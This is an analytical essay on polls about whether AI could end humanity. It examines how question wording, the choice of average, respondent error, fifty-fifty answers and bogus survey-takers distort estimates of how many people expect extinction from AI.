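The 63% total leaves out the 15% who said the risk was very small, although they also think AI could destroy humanity. Including them brings the total to 78%. The 63% figure therefore understates how many people think extinction is possible and greatly overstates how many expect it. An editor could have used the same survey to report, just as accurately, that 48% of Americans think the risk is moderate at most, while 37% think it is greater than that.

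Headline writers then moved from risk to emotion. The Express Tribune wrote that a majority "see risk", while Common Dreams wrote that 63% "fear" the end of humanity. Landymore (2026) went furthest, with the title *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*. But Politico asked how large the risk was, and a person can see a moderate risk without being terrified. In the spring, when YouGov asked respondents to choose from a list of feelings about advances in AI, 54% chose "cautious" and 47% "concerned", but only 23% chose "scared". Fear may have grown over the summer, but the share who were scared would have had to more than double to reach a majority.

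Talking Points Memo's *AI Isn’t Conscious But Are Its Feelings Getting Hurt?* also took the Politico result as a sign of strong negative feeling about AI. But it treated fear of extinction and opposition to data centres as distinct kinds of hostility, which fits Annenberg's results.

Quinnipiac's headline figure of 73% has a similar problem. It combines the 38% who were very concerned with the 35% who were somewhat concerned, and people can be somewhat concerned about a potential threat without thinking it is likely.

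### What people have in mind

The questions in the table don't specify how AI would end humanity, so respondents supply their own scenario. Many are probably imagining people using AI to do it. In Quinnipiac's poll, 52% of respondents were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity, and 33% about autonomous AI agents doing so. 12% gave no opinion, and 2% volunteered that neither would happen.

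At most 45% of the people concerned about human survival chiefly feared a machine takeover. That would be the share if the 33% of respondents who were more concerned about autonomous agents were all among the 73% concerned about human survival. The other 55% would be people who were more concerned about human misuse or didn't choose between the two.

Quinnipiac made people choose their bigger fear, so its result doesn't mean that most people dismiss the danger from autonomous systems. CBS News asked about each fear separately and found that most Americans worried about AI acting on its own to harm people, and even more worried about people using it to harm others, so many evidently have both fears.

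Beliefs about AI's abilities also suggest that people aren't all thinking of a takeover. In YouGov's spring survey, 10% said AI was already more intelligent than people, and another 44% thought it very or somewhat likely to become so. The total, 54%, is almost exactly the share of Yahoo's respondents who had said six months earlier that AI was likely to destroy humanity. It is plausible that many respondents were thinking of disasters that don't need superhuman AI, such as a war fought with AI weapons. If respondents all thought that only AI smarter than people could cause extinction, nearly everyone who expected such AI would also have to expect it to destroy humanity, which is less plausible.

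Some people may have taken "humanity" to mean the qualities that make people human. Half of YouGov's respondents were very concerned about AI diminishing human creativity and drive, and a person with that fear could sincerely agree that AI will destroy humanity without having deaths in mind. It is hard to say how common this reading is, but YouGov's phrase "the end of the human race on Earth" is much harder to read that way.

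A question about extinction also leaves out people who fear that humans will lose control but survive. In the same survey, 57% were very concerned about a decline of human oversight in decision-making, more than three times the share who were very concerned about the end of the human race. The definition of p(doom) used here includes permanent disempowerment, but most of those 57% were probably thinking of something more ordinary, such as a computer rejecting their loan application.

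YouGov's *Public attitudes on artificial intelligence tend to be neutral to pessimistic*, published during the 2023 AI Safety Summit in Britain, found that only 18% of Britons thought first of risks to humanity's survival when AI came up. Half thought first of everyday matters such as jobs and society.

### AI compared with other ways humanity could end

A poll that asks only about AI can't show whether people think AI is especially dangerous or expect the worst in general. Another comment in *Don’t worry, there’s still time to polarize it* cites a survey in which more than half of young people thought humanity was doomed because of climate change. When YouGov (2025) asked 1,128 US adult citizens in August 2025 to choose from a list up to three things most likely to cause human extinction, AI came fifth.

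Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, instead used an open question. Between 31 July and 2 August 2024, it asked 1,452 adults in Great Britain to write down the three things most likely to lead to human extinction in the next 100 years. It recruited them through Prolific, an online platform whose members volunteer for studies, and weighted the answers to match the British population. A language model sorted the answers into categories, and people then checked the sorting. The results can be compared with those of a 2023 British YouGov poll that gave respondents a list of possible causes.

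| Cause of extinction | US, list (YouGov, 2025) | Britain, list (YouGov, 2023) | Britain, own words (Rethink Priorities, 2024) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war or weapons | 55% | 55% | 42% |
| Climate change | 34% | 38% | 58% |
| A pandemic | 26% | 29% | 37% |
| An asteroid or other cosmic event | 22% | 20% | 25% |
| AI or robots | 16% | 17% | 9% |

In Britain, the share of people naming AI was about half as high when they had to think of causes themselves as when they chose from a list. The fall is more striking because the open question should have raised every share, since nearly everyone who answered it gave three causes, while people choosing from the list seem to have picked about two. The shares for climate change, pandemics and cosmic events did rise. The share for nuclear weapons fell, but probably because many people wrote "war" instead, and 75% named either war or weapons of mass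 destruction. There is no similar explanation for the fall in AI's share.

Rethink Priorities suggests two possible reasons. People may not think of extinction from AI until a pollster mentions it, and then find it plausible. Or they may think of it but leave it out for fear of looking silly, and seeing it on a list reassures them that it is an acceptable answer. The survey can't distinguish between these explanations. Rethink Priorities also cites a study from outside Britain by the Existential Risk Observatory, a group that campaigns on such dangers, in which about 7% of Americans and 11% of Dutch respondents named AI in their own words. All these open-question surveys predate the warnings of 2026, so the shares may be higher now.

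Rankings can mislead when people compare groups. In the American list, 12% of Democrats and 18% of Republicans chose AI, a gap that could be due to chance. Yet in September 2026 liberals were much more concerned than conservatives about AI ending the human race. The limit of three choices may explain the difference, because 56% of Democrats used one of theirs on climate change, compared with 12% of Republicans. Rethink Priorities gives the same explanation for its finding that voters for Reform UK, a right-wing party, tended to be the most likely to name AI. They rarely mentioned climate change, which left room for a less obvious answer.

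In August 2025, only 16% of Americans picked AI from a list when asked which causes of human extinction were likeliest. The share who think AI will probably cause extinction should be no higher than that, because anyone who gives AI more than an even chance must give every other separate cause less than an even chance, and so should pick AI. The share could be lower, since a person who puts the chance of extinction from any cause at one in a thousand can still say which causes are likeliest.

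Two months later, 53% of Yahoo's respondents said that AI was likely to destroy humanity. Taken literally, the two results are very hard to reconcile. If at most 16% gave AI more than an even chance of causing extinction, at least 37 of those 53 points, or about 70%, came from people who meant something weaker by "likely" or by "destroy humanity". Most of the gap seems unlikely to come from any small shift in opinion over two months, or from people who may have ticked "nuclear war" on YouGov's list while imagining that AI would start it.

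### The range the answers support

Questions about concern, at 45% to 73%, give only an upper limit, because they include people who worry about extinction without thinking it likely. Yahoo's 53% came from a question about likelihood, but it is too high to take at face value. Even in September 2026, after months of alarming news, only 37% of Politico's respondents rated the risk above "moderate", and someone who thought extinction more likely than not would be unlikely to call the risk moderate. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) gives a lower figure for "likely", 27% of registered voters.

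The questions with worded answers therefore suggest that between about 17% and 37% of Americans expect AI to destroy humanity. The lower figure counts only those who chose "almost certain", and the higher one adds everyone who saw a significant risk, including many who probably think extinction unlikely. On the YouGov list, a year earlier, 16% ranked AI among the likeliest causes of extinction. That favours the lower end of the range and casts some doubt even on the 17%, because people who are almost certain that AI will cause extinction should be only some of those who rank it among the likeliest causes. Either belief in extinction rose sharply during the year, or some of the people who chose "almost certain" didn't mean it literally.

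## How can the average estimate be high when few people expect catastrophe?

A minority who give very high percentages can raise the average a lot, and people who think the danger is tiny can't offset them, because nobody can answer less than zero. The average can therefore be 26% even when most people think extinction from AI is unlikely.

The high average estimate comes from Rethink Priorities (2023), which asked Americans on 2 and 3 June 2023 for the percentage chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. A number is less vague than "likely" or "significant risk". The 2,407 respondents, all of whom passed two attention checks, came from Prolific, the volunteer platform that Rethink Priorities later used in Britain. The invitation mentioned only "current attitudes", so people didn't sign up out of an interest in AI. The researchers modelled how answers varied with traits such as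 age, education, income and party, and used the model to predict the answers of the whole adult population. Weighting the sample by how often people use the internet gave nearly the same results, although no online survey can reach people who are never online.

The median was 15%, but the most common answer was around 1%, and an estimated 13% of adults would say exactly zero. Rethink Priorities warned that the average could mislead and said reports should preferably show the full distribution of answers. It also expected the answers to depend heavily on how pollsters ask the question. Two months earlier, 66% had chosen "not at all likely" on a scale that used words instead of numbers.

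A mean of 26% is the average of the probabilities people gave, not the share of people who expect extinction. That share could be close to 26%, but only by coincidence. The median shows that the typical American doesn't put the chance at about one in four.

### What the mean and median leave open

The median and mean together give some information about the size of the high-probability group. With a median of 15%, nobody in the lower half of the population gives more than 15%, which limits how much that half can add to the mean:

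Lower half: at most 0.5 × 15 = 7.5 points

Upper half: at least 26 − 7.5 = 18.5 points

Average within the upper half: at least 18.5 / 0.5 = 37%

With a mean of 26% and a median of 15%, the upper half of estimates must average at least 37%, but that could happen without anyone going above 50%. Suppose 51% of people say 15% and the other 49% say 37%. The mean rounds to 26% and the median is 15%. Now suppose 49% say 1%, 2% say 15%, and 49% say 51%. The mean and median are the same as before, but nearly half the population thinks extinction is more likely than not.

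The 13% of people who answered zero add nothing to the mean. The other 37% in the lower half answered at most 15%, so they add at most 0.37 × 15, or about 5.6 points, and the upper half must average at least about 41%. In principle everyone in the upper half could have answered 41%, but in practice some will have answered 20% or 30%, and others must then have answered much more. If half of the upper half averages 25%, the remaining quarter of the population has to average at least about 57%. It would therefore be very surprising if nobody in the survey had answered above 50%, though we can't tell from this arithmetic how many did.

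A rough estimate is possible if we assume that the answers follow a smooth curve. Statisticians often use the beta distribution for quantities between 0 and 1, and only one beta distribution has a mean of 26% and a median of 15% (its parameters are about 0.4 and 1.14). It places about 13% of people below 0.5%, close to the share who would answer zero. That share wasn't used to choose the curve, so the match is mild evidence that the curve fits.

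| Threshold | Share above it that the mean, median and zero answers allow | Share above it on the smooth curve |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 50% to 87% | 58% |
| 50% | None to just under 50% | 21% |
| 90% | None to about 25% | 3% |

An older survey can be used to check the method because its results include the share of high answers. In July 2018, researchers asked 395 Americans recruited through an online marketplace for small jobs to type in the chance that humans would go extinct from any cause within each of three periods.

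| Period | Median | Mean | Share answering 50% or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 years | 1% | 8% | 6% |
| 100 years | 5% | 16% | 13% |
| 500 years | 20% | 29% | 30% |

A beta distribution with the mean and median of the 100-year answers puts about 10% of people above 50%. The actual figure was 13%, but that includes people who said exactly 50%, so the curve fits reasonably well. Rethink Priorities' mean and median fall between those of the 100-year and 500-year answers. If its respondents' answers were spread similarly, between 13% and 30% of them gave 50% or more.

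Both methods suggest that roughly a fifth of American adults in 2023 would have given a figure of at least 50%. This is towards the lower end of the 17% to 37% range that the 2026 worded questions support. What people would answer may also differ from what they believe, partly because some people say "50%" when they have no idea.

### Other percentages from the public

The median can depend heavily on how the question is asked. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 912 college graduates, run alongside a forecasting tournament on threats to humanity. Their median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 2%. People from the same sample later filled in the blank in "a 1-in-X chance", after seeing examples such as a coin landing tails (1 in 2), dying from lightning (1 in 300,000) and a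 random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). Their median was 1 in 30 million.

Since 2% is 1 in 50, the new median was 600,000 times lower. The organisers changed both the format and the examples, so it isn't clear which mattered more. Odds may make people think of lotteries, while percentages remind them of elections and weather forecasts, where figures below 1% are rare. The examples may also have suggested that very small numbers were reasonable answers. Either way, many people seem to believe vaguely that extinction is possible but very unlikely, without having a particular number in mind.

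This instability affects the mean and the share of high answers much less. If most people switch from 2% to 1 in 30 million, the mean falls by less than two points, and the people who said 80% need not change their answers. In 2017, Spencer Greenberg ran surveys on the chance of extinction from any cause within 50 years. The medians ranged from 0.00001% to 1%, a factor of 100,000, and the extremes came from two samples of over 200 people who answered the same question. But the means and the share of people who put the chance at 50% or more both stayed between 11% and 18%.

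The share of high answers does vary with the format, however. In the 2018 survey, where people typed their own numbers, only 6% gave 50% or more for the same period. Melanie Randle and Richard Eckersley asked 2,073 people in four English-speaking countries in 2013 about the next 100 years, and 24% gave 50% or more, compared with 13% in the 2018 survey. Their respondents had to choose from a list on which the lowest option was 1 in 100 and 2 in 10 was labeled "slight possibility". Someone with a mild concern who chose by the wording could easily have picked a high number. These differences, of a factor of two or three, are still far smaller than the swings in the median.

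More recent percentages come from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which regularly surveys AI experts, members of the public and "superforecasters" (people with excellent forecasting records) about the future of AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports answers from 19 May to 10 June 2026. Respondents estimated the chance that, by the end of 2050, AI would cause an event that killed at least 50 people or did $100 billion of damage. The public put it at 35%, well below the experts' 62% and the superforecasters' 70%.

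Human extinction caused by AI would count as such an event, so nobody can consistently think extinction by 2050 is more likely than this much smaller disaster. If the 35% is a median, as the figures for the other two groups are, at most half of the public panel can consistently belong to the high-probability group for that date. This limit is no tighter than the one from 2023, and it doesn't apply to people who expect extinction later in the century.

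The 35% also looks odd beside the 2023 median of 15%. An event that kills everyone would cause about 160 million times as many deaths as one that kills 50 people, yet the public's figure for the smaller event is little more than twice as high. The comparison is loose because the dates and samples differ and the 2023 question allowed an extra 50 years. Still, the small gap fits the idea that people asked for percentages about alarming events tend to choose from a fairly narrow range of familiar numbers, however extreme the event is.

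The public may give low estimates because it expects AI to be less capable, rather than because it trusts AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) asked when AI would succeed at least 80% of the time on software tasks that take a human expert eight hours. The median answer was 2037 among the public and 2030 among experts. But 42% of the public panel expected AI to have a positive impact on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 16% in Pew's probability sample. The two surveys may have offered different answer options, but the panel may also view AI more favorably than the country does, in which case its 35% may be a little low.

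The choice of sample can matter even more than the choice of question. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* surveyed people at a Harvard talk about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Before the talk, their mean estimate was 50.5% and their median was 50%. Afterwards, the median was 70%. The question covered severe disempowerment as well as extinction and assumed that AI development went ahead unimpeded, both of which would raise the figures. Even so, self-selection probably explains much of the gap between this audience and the general public.

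In the Harvard result, the median after the talk was 70%, so at least half of the audience gave 70% or more and were in the high-probability group. The general public's median is far below 50%, so we can't infer a minimum size for the group from it.

### How 70% can worry while 6% expect catastrophe

A hypothetical population shows how a fairly high average estimate and widespread worry can coexist with a very small group who expect catastrophe. Suppose 6% of people expect catastrophe and put its chance at 80% on average, 34% see it as a real possibility and average 25%, and 60% think it remote and average 5%. Suppose also that everyone in the first two groups is worried, along with half of the third.

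| Group | Share of people | Average estimate | Points added to the mean | Worried, as a share of all people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expect catastrophe | 6% | 80% | 4.8 | 6% |
| See a real possibility | 34% | 25% | 8.5 | 34% |
| Think it remote | 60% | 5% | 3.0 | 30% |
| Everyone | 100% | 16.3% | 16.3 | 70% |

People who expect catastrophe are only 6% of the population, but they contribute 4.8 of the 16.3 points in the mean, or about 29%. Without them, the average would still be about 12%. More than half of the mean comes from people who see a real possibility of catastrophe but think it probably won't happen.

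The smallest group accounts for even less of the worry. Only 6 in every 70 worried people, or about 9%, expect catastrophe. Most worried people put the chance at 25% or lower.

The share of people a pollster reports as believing in catastrophe also depends on the probability used as the cutoff. If everyone gives exactly their group's average estimate, 40% of the population is above 10%, 6% is above 50%, and nobody is above 90%. Real people would vary within each group. Suppose the group that expects catastrophe is made up of 2% of the population who say 95% and 4% who say 72.5%, which keeps the group's average at 80%. Suppose also that the group that thinks it remote is made up of 10% of the population who say 15% and 50% who say 3%, which keeps that average at 5%. Everyone in the middle group stays between 10% and 50%.

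| Threshold | Share above it if everyone gives their group's average | Share above it if people vary within groups |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 40% | 50% |
| 50% | 6% | 6% |
| 90% | None | 2% |

Two journalists could describe the same beliefs differently using the last column. One could report that half the public sees a serious chance of catastrophe, and the other that just one person in fifty is nearly certain of it.

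The example's 70% is close to the 73% who were concerned about human survival in the Quinnipiac University Poll. If only one in ten of the people who think catastrophe is remote are worried, instead of half, the total worried falls to 46% (6 + 34 + 6). YouGov found the same share concerned about extinction from AI in April 2023, two months before the Rethink Priorities survey. The careers organisation 80,000 Hours called that figure "surprisingly high" in *The public is more concerned about AI causing extinction than we thought*. It would be less surprising if many of those people thought the chance was small but worried about it anyway.

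Worry can also look much rarer than this even if people's probability estimates stay the same. In the same June 2023 survey that produced the mean of 26%, Rethink Priorities estimated that 68% of adults worried at most "only a little bit" in their daily lives about AI's negative effects. The question covered every kind of negative effect, so more people should report worry than if it had asked only about extinction, but worrying in daily life is a demanding standard. The invented population would match the remaining 32% if everyone who expects catastrophe worried more than "only a little bit", along with about three-quarters of those who see a real possibility of it and none of the rest.

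Support for action is also only loosely related to probability estimates. In June 2023, 59% of adults agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Only about half gave a probability above 15%, so at least 9% of adults must have agreed while putting the chance at about 15% or less. The true share could be much higher, because the 9% figure assumes that everyone who gave a probability above 15% agreed.

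### What the example assumes and what could replace it

The 6% in this example is an assumption, so the example can't be evidence that the real figure is 6%. It shows only that a small high-probability group is compatible with a mean of 16.3% and with 70% of people worrying. A group more than three times as large is also compatible with both. Suppose 20% of people give an average estimate of 70% and the other 80% give an average of 2.9%. The first group adds 14 points to the mean and the second adds 2.3, which again makes 16.3%. If everyone in the first group worries, along with five in eight of the others, 70% of people still worry.

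The middle group averages 25%, but some of its members could still be above 50%. Suppose 4% of the population were in this group and said 60%, while the rest of the group, another 30% of the population, averaged about 20%. The group's average would still be 25%, but the share of the population above 50% would be 10%, not the 6% found by counting only the top group.

The rule linking worry to probability is the weakest assumption, because someone who gives a 5% estimate may or may not be frightened. If nobody in the largest group worried, the total share who worry would be 40%, and if everyone in it did, the total would be 100%. The example also assumes that everyone who expects catastrophe is worried, but the retired engineer described earlier expects it and isn't.

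Individual answers could replace all of these assumptions. If the same people state both a probability and a level of worry, an analyst can count how many worried people gave a probability above each threshold. Rethink Priorities asked its 2,407 respondents for both. A group of about 144 people would make up 6% of that sample, with a margin of error of about one percentage point either way, ignoring the effects of weighting. Among the 89 people who completed both surveys at Harvard, 6% would be about five people, far too few to describe.

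Such a count would be most useful if it had separate rows for people who say exactly 50% and people who say zero. Including or excluding the 50% answers could change the size of the high-probability group considerably. A pollster could ask a random half of the sample for odds and the other half for percentages, using the same examples for both, to see whether the high answers appear in both formats. The pollster would also need to specify the date and say whether permanent disempowerment counts.

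## How many of the high answers are noise?

More than half of the high answers could be noise if one in ten people who don't expect catastrophe give a high answer by mistake. That is a higher error rate than the Pew Research Center has found among adults in general, but lower than it has found among young adults in some online polls. Mistakes matter this much because few people expect catastrophe, which leaves nearly everyone in the sample able to give a high answer by mistake.

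### How a small error swamps a small group

Suppose a pollster interviews 1,000 people, and 30 of them (3%) really think AI will probably end humanity. The pollster correctly counts 27 of those 30 (90%), but also wrongly counts about 49 of the other 970 (5%), who misread the question, tick the wrong box or don't care what they answer. The poll would then show about 7.6%, more than twice the true share, and nearly two-thirds of the people counted would be false positives.

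The general formula is:

observed share = s × t + (1 − c) × (1 − t)

Here t is the true share, s is the chance that the pollster counts a real member of the group, and c is the chance that the pollster leaves out a non-member. In the example:

0.90 × 0.03 + 0.05 × 0.97 = 0.027 + 0.0485 = 0.0755

The two kinds of mistake don't cancel out, because one applies to 30 people and the other to 970. With these error rates, they would balance only if the group made up a third of the population. The poll overestimates the size of any smaller group.

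Solving the formula for the true share gives:

t = (observed share − (1 − c)) / (s + c − 1)

The table applies this to the 17% of Americans who told Politico's pollster that AI was "almost certain" to destroy humanity. The error rates are assumptions chosen for illustration.

| Real members counted (s) | Non-members wrongly counted (1 − c) | True share behind an observed 17% | False positives among the 17% |
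|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1% | 18.0% | 5% |
| 90% | 5% | 14.1% | 25% |
| 90% | 10% | 8.8% | 54% |
| 90% | 15% | 2.7% | 86% |
| 60% | 5% | 21.8% | 23% |
| 60% | 10% | 14.0% | 51% |

The answer depends heavily on how often the poll wrongly counts people who don't hold the belief as believers. If it miscounted 17% of them, it would show 17% even if nobody held the belief.

### "Fifty-fifty" and round numbers

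When a survey asks for a percentage, some people write "50" because they have no idea. In *Fifty-fifty=50%?*, Fischhoff and De Bruin (1999) examined surveys about fairly unlikely events, such as dying from breast cancer, and described a suspicious cluster of answers at 50. The cluster appeared when people had to supply their own number and disappeared when they chose from a scale with explicit options. The people who answered 50 were apparently thinking of the phrase "fifty-fifty", which people often use to mean that they don't know.

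Bruine de Bruin and Carman (2012), in *Measuring risk perceptions*, tested this by asking 1,020 people to estimate their chances of living or dying over the next 10 years, then asking whether they had given a good estimate or didn't know. People who had answered 50% were more likely than others to say they didn't know, which helped explain why people with less education or weaker number skills gave 50% as their answer more often. Estimates from people who said they didn't know were also less closely related to their age and illnesses, so they were worse guides to the real risk.

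This habit has little effect on an average but can have a large effect on a count. Suppose a tenth of the people in Rethink Priorities' June 2023 survey wrote 50% because they had no idea. Removing them would lower the mean only from 26% to about 23%, but including them would add ten percentage points to the share who answered "50% or more". Counting only answers above 50% excludes them, but it also excludes anyone who believes the chance is 60% and says "fifty-fifty".

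*What Number is “Fifty‐Fifty”?* (Bruine de Bruin, Fischbeck and colleagues, 2002) offers two ways to correct answers from completed surveys. Both estimate how many people would have said 50% on a numeric scale, then spread the excess 50% answers over other values. The researchers applied the methods to experts on groundwater pollution, so they evidently didn't think only the public had this problem.

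Politico's poll offered worded answers instead of percentages, so responses couldn't cluster at 50%. Someone with no idea might choose "moderate risk" instead, which would inflate the headline figure of 63% but not the 17%.

Rounding has less effect on the number of high answers. Someone who thinks the chance is 47% may say 50%, but rounding wouldn't turn 5% into 70%. It matters more at the bottom of the scale, where someone who believes the chance is one in 10,000 but doesn't want to say zero may answer 1%, which is a hundred times their actual estimate.

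### Agreeing with whatever the pollster puts

People who are confused or have no opinion tend to give a positive answer, especially when a survey asks them to agree or disagree with a statement. Pew Research Center's *Online opt-in polls can produce misleading results* calls this acquiescence bias.

The tendency to agree with survey statements could have a large effect on answers about AI. AI Impacts' *Surveys of US public opinion on AI* (2022, updated until 2024) includes a 2017 Morning Consult survey in which 50% agreed that AI was humanity's greatest existential threat and 31% disagreed. A year later, another survey asked people to judge 15 global risks, and AI came out near the bottom. In April 2023, Rethink Priorities asked people to pick the most likely cause of human extinction from a short list, and only 4% chose AI. The samples and dates differ, but public attention to AI grew between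 2017 and 2023, so a real change in opinion probably doesn't explain the fall from 50% to 4%. It is much easier to agree that AI is the greatest threat than to choose it over nuclear war.

The AI Policy Institute's *AI Crosstabs*, from an organisation that campaigns for caution about AI, still used this format in June 2026. In that survey, 84% of 1,007 likely voters agreed with a statement that losing control of powerful AI was a serious risk and that Congress should address it. People who cared only about the second claim had reason to agree with the whole statement. The survey also found that 86% agreed that the most powerful systems should have a guaranteed "off switch". When it asked about government safety testing and gave an argument on each side, support was 59%. Safety testing is a different proposal, but part of the gap is probably because the other two statements came with no opposing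 argument.

Politico's question about extinction is less vulnerable, because it gave respondents no statement to agree with.

### People who aren't really answering

Some members of opt-in panels will click any answer to get the reward. Kennedy, Hatley and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing the Risks to Online Polls From Bogus Respondents*, compared more than 60,000 interviews from six online sources used for American polls. They classed respondents as bogus if they took the survey more than once, said they lived abroad, approved of everything, or repeatedly wrote irrelevant answers, such as "Great product". Between 4% and 7% of the interviews from opt-in sources were bogus, compared with 1% in two panels recruited from randomly selected home addresses.

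These respondents tend to answer positively rather than at random. 78% of them approved of Donald Trump's performance as president and 84% approved of Barack Obama's health care law, two views that few Americans hold together. Standard checks miss most of them. 84% passed an attention check that told them to choose "Silver", and 87% passed a check for answering too quickly. The AI Policy Institute weights its respondents by whether they pass attention checks, and Rethink Priorities excludes anyone who fails either of two. Both precautions help, but Kennedy and colleagues' results suggest that many bogus answers get through.

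If 4% to 7% of Politico's sample were bogus and every one of them chose "almost certain", the share among genuine respondents would be between 11% and 14%. Bogus respondents probably distort the result less than this, because they favour answers that sound positive, and predicting humanity's destruction doesn't obviously sound positive. However, the 4% to 7% range comes from 2019, and according to *Pew Research warns AI-generated polling and fake respondents threaten survey accuracy* (2026), Pew's researchers think opt-in surveys are increasingly vulnerable to fraud that uses AI.

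The error rate can also be much higher within particular groups. In a 2022 experiment, the Pew Research Center asked members of an opt-in sample whether they had a licence to operate a nuclear submarine, and 12% of adults under 30 said yes. The true share is practically zero, so nearly all of those answers were false positives, and the error rate (1 − c) for young adults was about 12%.

The error was even larger for a question about the Holocaust. In December 2023, a widely reported opt-in poll found that 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust was a myth. Pew put the same question to a probability sample a month later and found 3%. If 3% was the true share and the first poll counted all of those people, it must also have wrongly counted about 17.5% of everyone else as agreeing. With an error rate that high, a poll could get Politico's 17% even if the true share were zero.

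It is unlikely to apply to the whole adult population, though. Pew Research Center's *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls* explains that bogus respondents disproportionately claim to be young or Hispanic, possibly because researchers want more people from those groups, which makes it easier to qualify for a survey by claiming to belong to one. Results for young adults therefore need particular care. YouGov found in April 2023 that 60% of adults under 30 were concerned about AI ending humanity, compared with 30% of those aged 65 and over. Bogus respondents could explain some of that gap, but probably not all of it, since Pew's and Annenberg's probability samples also found young adults more pessimistic about AI.

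### What happens when pollsters change the question

In April 2023, YouGov tested its question about extinction by changing the questions that came before it. In the original survey, 20,810 adults first answered questions about AI overtaking human intelligence and about a pause in AI development. The question about a pause mentioned "profound risks to society and humanity", which critics thought might have alarmed people.

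A few days later, YouGov asked 1,000 other people without that introduction. It also asked about eight other possible causes of extinction and let people say beforehand that AI could not possibly end humanity, which 10% did. The share who were very concerned went from 19% to 18%, and the share who were somewhat concerned went from 27% to 28%. Another firm, Conjointly, got similar results with the same question.

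The introduction therefore seems to have had little effect on how many people said they were concerned. The share who were not concerned rose from 40% to 47% according to AI Impacts, mostly because fewer people had no opinion. Perhaps being able to call extinction impossible gave some unsure people an answer they were happy with.

Polls about concern agree closely when pollsters use nearly the same question, but larger changes to the question produce larger differences in the results. In July 2023, the AI Policy Institute asked 1,001 voters on YouGov's panel how concerned they were about a threat to the existence of the human race. It offered "extremely" as well as "very" and "somewhat", and 76% chose one of the three. In YouGov's own surveys, which didn't offer "extremely", 46% chose "very" or "somewhat".

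Matching totals also can't rule out false positives. If the same proportion of people misread a question every time, every poll that uses it will be wrong by the same amount. YouGov's second survey contains some signs of false positives. One in ten respondents were at least somewhat concerned about all nine causes of extinction, including an alien invasion and a worldwide inability to have children. Some may be anxious people who meant it, and others may have clicked down the same column. But 40% of the remaining respondents were concerned about AI, so this group doesn't explain most of the result, even if none of them meant it.

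Many people also seem to form their opinion while answering. Before naming any causes, YouGov asked how concerned people were about the end of the human race, and 43% were at least somewhat concerned. Later in the same survey, 66% were concerned about nuclear weapons ending the human race. So at least 23% of respondents were concerned about nuclear weapons ending humanity after saying they weren't concerned about humanity ending. They may not have thought of nuclear weapons until YouGov mentioned them. This makes it hard to treat the answers as reports of a settled belief, although it isn't random error.

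### The same organisation, two very different results

The 2023 surveys by Rethink Priorities look even less consistent. In April, 66% of respondents chose "not at all likely", but in June the median answer was 15%. Taken at face value, the results would mean that many people changed their minds within seven weeks.

Much of the difference could come from the time periods in the questions. *US public opinion of AI policy and risk* (Elsey and Moss, 2023) reports that the April survey asked about the next 10 and 50 years, whereas the June survey asked about the period up to 2100. In April, only 9% thought extinction was at least moderately likely within 10 years, but 22% thought so for 50 years. The 66% probably belongs to the 10-year question. If it belonged to the 50-year one, only 12% would have chosen "only slightly likely", about half as many as chose the stronger answers.

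Someone could give both answers without contradiction. Suppose a person puts the chance of extinction by 2100 at 15% and thinks the danger is the same every year. The chance is then about 2% over the next 10 years, which many people would call "not at all likely", and about 10% over the next 50.

The June respondents also read the scientists' statement about the risk of extinction from AI, which may have raised their percentages if they read it first. For these reasons, the difference between 66% and 15% is weak evidence that people were answering at random.

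A March 2023 survey by Public First is better evidence that the format matters. It asked Americans to choose one of six options for the risk that AI would cause extinction within 100 years. The median was 1%, the third-lowest option. Rethink Priorities asked about a shorter period, so its figure should have been lower, but it was 15 times as high.

As in the forecasting survey described earlier, the format seems to have changed the median a great deal. We can't infer much about the highest answers from that, because the median could be 1% whether a fifth of people chose the top option or nobody did.

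### Do people give the same answer twice?

Interviewing the same people twice is a better test than comparing totals because it shows whether the same individuals give the high answers both times. In 2026, the Annenberg Public Policy Center interviewed 1,241 people in both the spring and the summer. The correlation between their spring and summer answers about AI's expected impact on the country was 0.64. A correlation of 1 would mean everyone kept the same position relative to everyone else, and 0 would mean the spring answers didn't help predict the summer ones.

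If nobody's opinion changed and the errors in each wave were random, a correlation of 0.64 would mean that about 36% of the variation in answers was error. Some people surely did change their minds in four months, so the share due to error is probably lower. The correlation for how often people used AI, a question about behaviour, not opinion, was almost the same at 0.66, so general attitudes to AI are fairly stable by that standard.

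But they are less stable than the totals suggest. The share expecting a negative impact barely changed, even though many people changed their answers in one direction or the other. The calculation also covers only 1,089 of the 1,241 people. It probably leaves out those who said "not sure" in either wave, whose views may be the least settled.

Annenberg didn't ask about extinction, and answers on a subject so remote from daily life could well be less stable. The Harvard audience in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* answered a question on that subject twice, but they heard a talk about the danger in between, so any change in their answers could reflect unreliability, persuasion or both.

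Asking the same people the question again could reveal a lot about how much of Politico's 17% is noise. Suppose 90% of people who really hold the view choose "almost certain", 5% of everyone else choose it by mistake, and these errors are independent each time. About 69% of the people who chose "almost certain" the first time would then choose it again. If 15% of everyone else chose it by mistake, only about 26% would. Repeating the question would detect ordinary carelessness, but not mistakes that people make every time, such as always clicking the first answer.

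### Why the answers can't all be noise

If everyone in Politico's survey had clicked at random among the five worded answers and "don't know", each option would have received about 17%. "Almost certain" did receive 17%, but "moderate risk" received 26% and "none" only 7%. Chance alone would almost never produce differences that large in a sample of 2,064 people.

Random clickers would choose "none" as often as "almost certain". Only 7% of the sample chose "none", so random clicking can explain at most about 7 of the 17 percentage points for "almost certain". At least 10% of the sample must have had some other reason for choosing "almost certain", whether they believed it, misunderstood it or wanted to make a point.

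People's answers also differ too much between dangers to be random. In YouGov's 2023 survey, 66% were concerned about nuclear weapons ending humanity and 25% about an alien invasion doing so. If respondents had clicked at random, the two figures would have been about the same. But the 25% for aliens shows how many people will express concern about a remote possibility when a pollster suggests it.

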